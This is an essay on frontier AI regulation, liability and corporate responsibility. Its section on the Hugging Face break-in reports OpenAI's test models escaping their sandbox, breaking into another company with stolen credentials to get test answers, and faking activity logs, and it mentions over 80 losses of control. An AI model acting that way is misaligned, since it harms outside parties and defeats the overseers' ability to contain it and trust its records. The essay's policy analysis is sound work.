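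In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026 and copied much of California's law instead, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also dropped the special protection for whistleblowers, which California kept.

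The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay toward its costs, and that office can add reporting duties without a new law. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

The EU's AI Act gives officials power over the models themselves. Companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe must address the risk of large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce a risk. The European Commission, which includes the office, says it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

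| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
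| Can officials take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

A company with $68 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's third-quarter pace, could be fined up to about $2 billion under the EU AI Act. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing to hand over information the AI Office has requested.

Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, and it sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying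 with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

A court could also weaken the state laws before anyone enforces them. SpaceX's AI business is challenging another California law, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. If the judges apply "strict scrutiny", the test for the most serious restrictions on speech, very few disclosure laws would survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that such a ruling could also undo SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

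### Who writes the rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it responds. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable danger or a minimum standard for safeguards. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law, even if the promise had been part of the framework SB 53 requires.

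Gallagher points out that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate and more detailed document, remains voluntary.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises encourages them to make vague ones. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers from earlier, promises to run ten named tests before each release, while its rival Birch promises to "test appropriately". If each runs nine tests, Alder can be fined but Birch can't, and Alder's lawyers will advise it to make vaguer promises next year. Companies might also stop publishing ambitious goals if courts could enforce all of them, so Anthropic isn't necessarily acting in bad faith by putting such goals in a separate document.

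Gallagher also presents the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed safeguards may be a strength, because AI changes so quickly that legislators would probably write the wrong ones. But someone other than legislators or the companies could write the rules. An independent board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the accounting rules for American companies, and nobody expects a company to write the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested that governments set the results they want and license private bodies to work out how to test for them.

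### Proposals to test models before release

California came close to a stronger law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from technology companies, including OpenAI, and from eight of California's members of Congress, who called the risks it addressed hypothetical. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face break-in that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead.

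In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a federal law modeled on aviation safety regulation. Outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be government staff or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report accidents promptly.

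He had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important dangers. He changed his position after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding ways into computer systems.

Several members of Congress have proposed federal rules of different strengths:

- The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers put advanced models through a testing program at the Department of Energy before release. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.
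- The *Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan draft, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.
- Representative Greg Casar has called for regular mandatory tests by independent bodies and for mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

Congress has passed none of these bills, and any that haven't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. A fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the ban on releasing untested models would matter much more than the fine.

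### The administration's case against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Its main argument was that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and would slow the United States in its competition with China. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but, as Gallagher notes, didn't propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

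Simplicity is a weak argument for replacing state laws on frontier safety with a single national rule, because New York copied most of California's law and both laws spare developers with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties. The argument is stronger for chatbots, hiring software and faked images, where a single rule would be simpler for everyone and a small company could struggle to follow dozens of different laws. Wiener said he would welcome SB 53 as a national standard, but called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and forbid the states to act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The office of the California Attorney General (2025) announced that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general also opposed an attempt to override state laws through a defense bill. Trump's order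 can't repeal those laws, so developers have to obey them unless Congress or a court says otherwise.

The administration has relied mainly on the companies themselves for frontier safety, through the White House Accord, although Amodei's essay also credits it with an order that moved "incrementally" toward a greater role for government. The best argument for self-policing is that developers understand their models better than any official does and would lose a great deal in a disaster. Trump also expects lawsuits to punish careless companies. But most such lawsuits rely on state law, so a broad federal override of state laws could remove the threat meant to keep companies careful.

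### Objections to letting officials block a model

Regulators may lack the information they need to make good decisions, an objection Amodei himself raises, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek. A government can hire or license experts, but their tests will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose a regulator examines 20 models a year, and one of them is too dangerous to release. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. On average, the regulator will flag 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of the models it flags will be safe. A failed test would therefore be a good reason to hold a model for closer examination before deciding whether to ban it.

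Regulators can also be slow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's main example, often takes more than five years to certify a new aircraft, while AI models go out of date within months. A testing law would need a deadline in weeks and a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. Until 2016, an American company could usually start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't acted within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to decide first. Whether an AI company could release a model without a decision would determine whether an understaffed regulator mostly causes delays or mostly lets models through untested.

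The FAA also shows how a regulator can become too close to a company. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. After two crashes, a congressional investigation criticized the agency's oversight. An AI regulator would compete with developers for the same few thousand specialists, and developers pay far more, so it would probably be tempted to let their employees do its work too.

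Officials could also misuse a power to block releases for political ends. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted use of Claude. A president with this power could hold back a model because its maker had offended him or he disliked its answers about politics. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against favoritism. Published tests, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help, though a company might still give in if each week of delay cost it more than obeying. Disclosure laws are less open to this misuse because they give officials less to threaten companies with.

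A law can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, as the EU's does, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Still, a fixed testing period would reduce an American lead over foreign rivals less than a limit on the speed of research would. If each American model waited a month for testing before release, its developer could keep working on the next one. A four-month lead would shrink to three months in the market but stay at four in the laboratory. For the same reason, testing before release does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

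### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is one of the two main rules under which courts can make a developer pay for harm. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a second barrier around a hacking test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of $500 million in damage by one percentage point, it prevents $5 million of damage on average, so a developer that skips it is probably negligent.

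Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if the developer was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and a version of it to defective products.

The liability rule affects how much of a risky activity a company carries out, as well as how carefully. Suppose a hacking test is worth $600,000 to the developer but causes an average of $1 million in damage to others, even after every reasonable precaution. A developer liable only for negligence runs the test, because it doesn't have to pay for that damage. A strictly liable developer would have to pay, so it doesn't run the test. Strict liability could slow a race between developers in the same way, by making them pay for harm that reasonable care can't prevent. But it could also stop useful work. If the same test also gave other companies $2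 million worth of knowledge about defending themselves, society would benefit from it overall, but the strictly liable developer still wouldn't run it.

Competition can also weaken negligence law, because courts judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do. If every developer cuts its testing from months to days, a week of testing may start to look careful. Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits, though. In 1932, Hand held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most other tugs had none either, but he held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

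Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT in June 2026, claiming both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In Congress, the *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

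Some losses would go unpaid under either rule. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, nearby businesses sued for negligence over the income they lost when customers stayed away. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they couldn't recover that income because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a cloud service for a week, thousands of businesses that depended on it could also be unable to recover their lost income.

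### When a company can't pay

Suppose a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $400 million a year would be worth the money to society but not to the company. Even strict liability doesn't change this, because the company could pay for at most a tenth of the damage before going bankrupt.

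A smaller rival has even less reason to be careful. A company worth $10 billion would count the same danger as an expected loss of only $10 million a year, so liability could leave the richest developer paying for safeguards that its poorer competitors skip. Even the richest developers can't fully cover the damage from a catastrophe. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion before its listing, but most of that value depends on future profits, which would largely disappear if Claude caused a catastrophe.

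Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts charge companies in advance for catastrophes that could never be compensated, by awarding extra damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In the example, the company ignores $900 million of expected harm a year. If the danger also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, extra damages of $9 billion per accident would average $900 million a year, matching the harm the company ignores. This suits AI well because near misses seem to be much more common than disasters. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, so an accident that did $5 million in damage would seldom bring more than $45 million in extra damages.

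Governments can also require developers to carry insurance, so that victims get paid and insurers have a reason to check developers' safeguards. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. Buying the $400 million safeguard would then save the developer money, provided the insurer could see that it worked and lowered the premium accordingly. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, developers would have less reason to buy safeguards than they would without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the harm.

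No insurer is likely to offer that much cover. Insurers have few past accidents to base a price on, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. A smaller amount would still help. With $50 billion of properly priced insurance, the company in the example would have to count $150 billion of the possible damage instead of $100 billion.

A US law first passed in 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. This brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law limits their liability to that amount. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere. AI developers could share losses in the same way, but critics regard the nuclear limit as a subsidy because the public carries the risk of any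 losses above it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined the models to an isolated network with one service that could fetch software from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had told them to leave the network or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to the test.

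Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source five days later. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident companies must report under SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws involve actual injury, death or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

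KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. But the exclusion covers only tests for deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to call their behavior deceptive. It is still hard to prove that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. An official from California's emergency office told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

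Arnold and Llerena object that current laws require a company to establish that an incident is dangerous before reporting it. They argue that companies should report incidents so that officials can find out how dangerous they are. They would require developers to report unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures even when nobody is hurt, and would give officials the power to investigate. At present, outsiders learn only what the company allows. According to Mission Local, the investigators OpenAI invited examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had been adequate.

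California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state can prove this with internal documents, the case could provide direct evidence of how competition affects safety, which outsiders have mostly lacked.

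Bonta relies on two laws much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California must show that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Three paint makers paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021.

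According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and open effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents. If the whole industry tests models this way, OpenAI could more easily argue that it was no less careful than others, but the tugboat case suggests that a court needn't accept that argument.

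According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and change its practices. A court order on how the company contains its tests could prevent future harm more directly than an award of money after an accident.

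The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so its powers are strongest where a company didn't do what it said about its safeguards. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can get an order and impose fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order on privacy.

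The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act exempts some research, but those people said the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. One of the models OpenAI was testing was already available to the public, so the exemption may protect the company less for that model than for the unreleased one.

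| Who could act over the break-in | Under which rule | What they could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Negligence | Payment for its losses | Its losses seem to have been limited |
| California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changed practices, profits and $2,500 per violation | Proving that OpenAI misled people, or that the danger outweighed the value of the tests |
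| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Needs a misleading statement or a breach of OpenAI's own framework |
| The FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | An order, with fines if OpenAI breaks it | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| European Commission | AI Act | A fine, or limits on a model | The exemption for research |
| OpenAI's shareholders | Directors' duty to monitor the company | Money for the company itself | Proving that directors acted in bad faith |

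California and Delaware could also ask whether OpenAI has kept the conditions they set for its restructuring. Criminal charges look harder to bring, because the federal law against computer break-ins punishes people who enter a system intentionally, and no person at OpenAI seems to have chosen to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the United States would probably treat a similar break-in by a foreign government as a crime.

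### What international proposals would bind

California can sue a company on its own territory, but no country can make developers everywhere follow its rules. In late 2026, governments and the United Nations proposed several ways to coordinate:

| Proposal | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 9 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody by law; six countries and ten companies signed |
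| UN Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal, November 23 | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nobody yet |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact", November 30 | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Nobody yet; Britain will promote it as president of the G20 in 2027 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The call has no deadlines and sets no common limit on risk, so a signatory could decide that outside testing wasn't "appropriate" for a particular model. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, at least after an incident becomes public. As with the White House Accord, a signatory that lied to customers about keeping its commitments could also face penalties under consumer law.

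According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU is interested in a global deal now that the US midterm elections are over. Even a formal treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and each would need its own laws to control its companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, for example, gives each country considerable freedom in how it deals with private developers.

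Countries that join a treaty can put pressure on those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out meant losing customers. An AI treaty could close its members' markets to developers from countries without equivalent tests, or deny those developers advanced chips. This would put the most pressure on companies that sell access to their models, and would do much less about models that anyone can already download. It would probably fail if both the United States and China stayed out, because they make most of the leading models and treaty members would lose access to them.

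## Which actors are responsible, and for what

If the United States and China stay out of an AI treaty, nobody will have the job of limiting how fast the whole industry moves. Developers can say this is the job of governments, officials can say companies should regulate themselves, and investors can say they only provide the money. Each may be partly right, because "responsible" has several meanings.

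### Four meanings of "responsible"

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. Someone who asks who was responsible may want to know any of these things:

- *Who caused it.* OpenAI did, by running the test with its usual filters off. The people who wrote the faulty software through which the agents escaped also contributed.
- *Who deserves blame.* People deserve blame for a harm if they knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. The programmers may have had no way of knowing about the flaw. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight, and if that is true, its managers are to blame.
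- *Who owes compensation.* A guest who trips and breaks a vase should offer to pay for it, even if nobody could blame them for tripping. Strict liability applies a similar idea to companies.
- *Who has the task of preventing the next one.* This can fall to people who had no part in the last one, just as firefighters put out fires they didn't start.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the story of a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. The captain was already responsible for his passengers' safety before he did anything wrong, and he was later responsible for their deaths.

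Compensation for a victim's $10 million loss is a fixed sum, so if one company pays more, the others pay less. Blame is not a fixed sum, so even if Congress was negligent in passing no law, a developer that ran a reckless test is just as much to blame for that test.

### Four reasons to give someone the task

People usually give one of four reasons why a particular person or body should prevent a harm: they contribute to the danger, they benefit from the activity, they are able to prevent the harm, or they have legitimate authority to decide for everyone. Applied to AI, these reasons point to different actors:

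| | Contribution | Benefit | Ability | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build and release the models | Revenue and valuable shares | Can stop their own models, but not their rivals' | Over their own models only |
| Investors | Pay for computing power and staff | Returns on their shares | Can withhold money, but often can't outvote founders | Over their own money only |
| Employees | Do the work | Salaries and shares | Can refuse, report or resign | Over their own work only |
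| Governments | Encourage the race and buy its products | Taxes, and economic and military power | Can compel everyone in their territory, but know less than developers | To bind everyone, if they answer to the public |
| Users | Pay for the products, and sometimes misuse them | Useful products | Very little individually | Over their own use, and as voters |

Developers are responsible for making their own models safe because they contribute to the danger, benefit from the models and are able to make them safer. Limiting the speed of the whole industry is more a task for governments, which have the ability and authority to do it, even though developers contribute more to the danger. A developer may be able to influence its rivals, but that doesn't give it the right to make rules for them.

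A government that urges AI companies to hurry contributes to the race between them, which gives it an added reason to deal with the consequences. At the signing of the White House Accord, President Trump told executives that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, IANS reported.

The case for holding investors responsible is stronger for some than for others. A venture capitalist who puts $1 billion into Alder, one of the two invented developers from the earlier examples, can ask for a board seat or a safety condition. A teacher whose pension fund buys shares in every large listed company may own a tiny part of Alder without knowing it. Both benefit, but only the venture capitalist chose to invest in Alder and could have bargained.

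Ordinary users have even less influence. If a million people each pay Alder $240 a year, one cancellation reduces its revenue by a millionth. But a user who asks a model to help with a computer attack is a direct cause of the harm and deserves blame for it, even if the developer should have had better safeguards.

### What a company owes beyond obeying the law

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known argument against asking executives to serve the public. He argued that an executive works for the company's owners, who generally want "as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules of the society", including both the law and "ethical custom". If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the money comes from shareholders, customers or employees. In Friedman's view, the executive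 is then taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected officials.

He also doubted that executives would do this job well, because they know how to run a company but not how much it should sacrifice for a social goal or what its fair share would be. He rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. In his view, people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way without one.

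Friedman's argument gives AI companies less freedom than it may seem to. He accepted that owners could set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that people could spend their own money as they liked. Investors who buy shares in a public benefit corporation know that it may give up some profit. "Ethical custom" may also forbid a company to endanger strangers where no law does, though Friedman didn't explain what it includes.

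Friedman's comparison with taxes is also an argument against reckless developers. If Alder releases a model that has a small chance of killing thousands of people, it imposes that risk on people who never voted for its chief executive and may never have used its products. Friedman defended markets because everyone who takes part chooses to and benefits, but he accepted that politics has to settle some matters where this isn't possible. Someone who agrees with him should therefore want a government to set limits on dangerous AI, and be wary of executives who set them on their own.

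Stakeholder theorists think managers have a much wider duty, which is to take all stakeholders' interests into account. In *Strategic Management* (1984), the American philosopher R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a company's success or is affected by the company's pursuit of it. On this view, OpenAI should have considered Hugging Face's interests when it planned its test, even though Hugging Face owned no part of OpenAI and had no say in the decision.

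The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks this theory leaves managers with too many people to serve, according to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Well-organized groups get more attention, nobody can easily calculate who gains and loses, and it becomes unclear who the manager is accountable to. A developer that only has to weigh these interests could defend almost any release date, citing patients waiting for a cure as a reason to hurry or the possible victims of an attack as a reason to wait.

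Heath proposes a narrower rule. Society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually leads them to produce what people want at the lowest cost. They may therefore compete hard, and a gas-station owner who cuts prices needn't worry about how the owner across the street feels. But competition has this benefit only under certain conditions. A company that profits from a market failure, for example by imposing costs on outsiders or exploiting its customers' ignorance, undermines the reason for letting it seek profit.

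By this rule, Alder may take all of its rival Birch's customers by offering a better or cheaper model, but not by skipping a test that protects strangers or hiding a weakness from buyers. Heath also objects to companies creating barriers to entry, so Alder shouldn't ask for safety rules whose main effect is to exclude smaller rivals.

Heath's rule separates fair from unfair competition more clearly than Friedman or stakeholder theory does, but it is hard to apply when everyone else cheats. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that in real, imperfect markets Heath asks too much of companies if efficiency is the goal, and too little if it isn't. For example, a dye works may be unable to afford to clean its waste water unless its rivals clean theirs. A strict version of the rule would require it to clean the water even if it went out of business and its rivals polluted the river just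 as much. A more lenient version would let it keep polluting.

The reviewer also asks why a company would care more about market efficiency than about legal profit. An executive can learn from Heath's rule what is right and still have no motive to do it, so the rule doesn't remove the need for laws.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. Anthropic now uses a similar argument against pausing AI development on its own.

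The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who cares only about outcomes would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what he lets others do.

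An AI company can rely less on the argument than George can, because George would fill a post that exists anyway, while a new developer adds a competitor to the race. To justify its entry by its consequences, the developer has to show that it is replaceable, that its presence won't make its rivals much more dangerous, and that it would be safer than they are.

An AI developer is partly replaceable. Several companies are within months of one another, so if one had never existed, the others would probably have built similar models before long, and its investors and staff might have gone to them. But a delay of a few months may be valuable to safety researchers, and rivals might not fully replace the missing company's work. In Gan's model of the race, a single developer slowing down still makes a catastrophe less likely.

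One company's entry into the market probably speeds up the others. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and hurried out a chatbot of their own. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting such a race. Its restraint didn't prevent one, because OpenAI released ChatGPT.

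Suppose a company called Alder is deciding whether to join a race to build AI. Without Alder, the winner's AI will have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Alder's AI would have only a 10% chance, and Alder would have a one-in-four chance of winning. If its rivals carry on as before, Alder's entry lowers the overall chance of disaster to 17.5% (¼ × 10% + ¾ × 20%). But if they rush in response and their own risk rises to 24%, the overall chance becomes 20.5% (¼ × 10% + ¾ × 24%), and Alder should have stayed out. An increase of just over three percentage points in its rivals' risk is enough to cancel the benefit of Alder's AI being half as likely as theirs to cause a disaster.

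The argument for starting a safer AI company can't justify every entrant, because they can't all be safer than one another. Yet founders keep using it, and each new company has given the next founder another rival to worry about. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

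Company founders also tend to be self-confident. Suppose ten groups consider entering, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly believing that it would make the race safer. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Countries use the argument as well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reject it as a reason for the United States to race China. They argue that the United States might lose, that a race could set off a war, and that people could lose control of AI whichever country built it first. They also think that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a US attempt to win the race could provoke China into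 joining it.

Even when all three premises hold, the argument justifies entering only as long as the developer stays safer than the company that would replace it. If Alder's safeguards fall to Birch's level, Alder loses that justification. Alder also still owes compensation to anyone it harms, however good its reasons for building the model.

### When many people contribute to a harm

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The same is true of an AI company. One team trains a model, another shortens a test, a third writes the summary for the board, and the chief executive approves the release. If the model then causes a disaster, each of their contributions may have been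 necessary for it to happen, and none of them may have known the whole risk.

Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they acted freely. He thought it wasn't good enough to blame whoever is in charge, because that person may not have known what was happening or been able to control it. He also objected to blaming only the organization, because then nobody in it has to answer for anything. By his standard, someone who writes a misleading summary is still responsible for it when the chief executive relies on it. A chief executive who made sure that bad news never reached the board can't plead ignorance.

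Harm can result even when almost everyone follows the accepted rules. The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about clothing factories where employees work long hours in dangerous conditions. The factory owners are often directly to blame, but they compete for orders from brands, which compete for shoppers who want cheap clothes. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone whose actions help sustain such a system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame for it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can usually meet it only by acting together.

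Young expected more of people with more power or privilege, more interest in change, or a better chance of organizing with others. The chief executive of a frontier developer therefore has to do far more than a ChatGPT subscriber, who might only need to support a group that campaigns for a law. Cloud companies that rent computing power to developers and own shares in them would also have to do a lot.

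Young argues that victims also share this responsibility, because they have the greatest interest in change and often understand the problem best. Her argument is harder to accept when applied to people whom AI might harm without warning and who have no workplace or union in which to organize.

Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, objected in the foreword to Young's book that people who ignore this responsibility for years must eventually deserve blame for ignoring it. That seems right for AI executives. They didn't create competition, and in 2023 one of them might fairly have said there had been no time to address it. An executive who still says so years later should be able to name the common rules they have supported.

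### Companies that oppose the rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. If a developer opposes such a rule, its claim that it has to race without one is weak. A company forced to race by competition should usually welcome a rule that also binds its competitors.

A company can have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as Amodei's earlier worry that lawmakers would target the wrong dangers. An objection is more likely to be honest if the company proposed another way to address the same danger and still supported that proposal when lawmakers were ready to vote on it.

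OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 may have made no difference, since the bill had other opponents and Newsom might have vetoed it anyway. In that case OpenAI didn't cause the lack of a rule, but it still can't claim to have wanted one. OpenAI and Newsom have since moved toward regulation, and Newsom has told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

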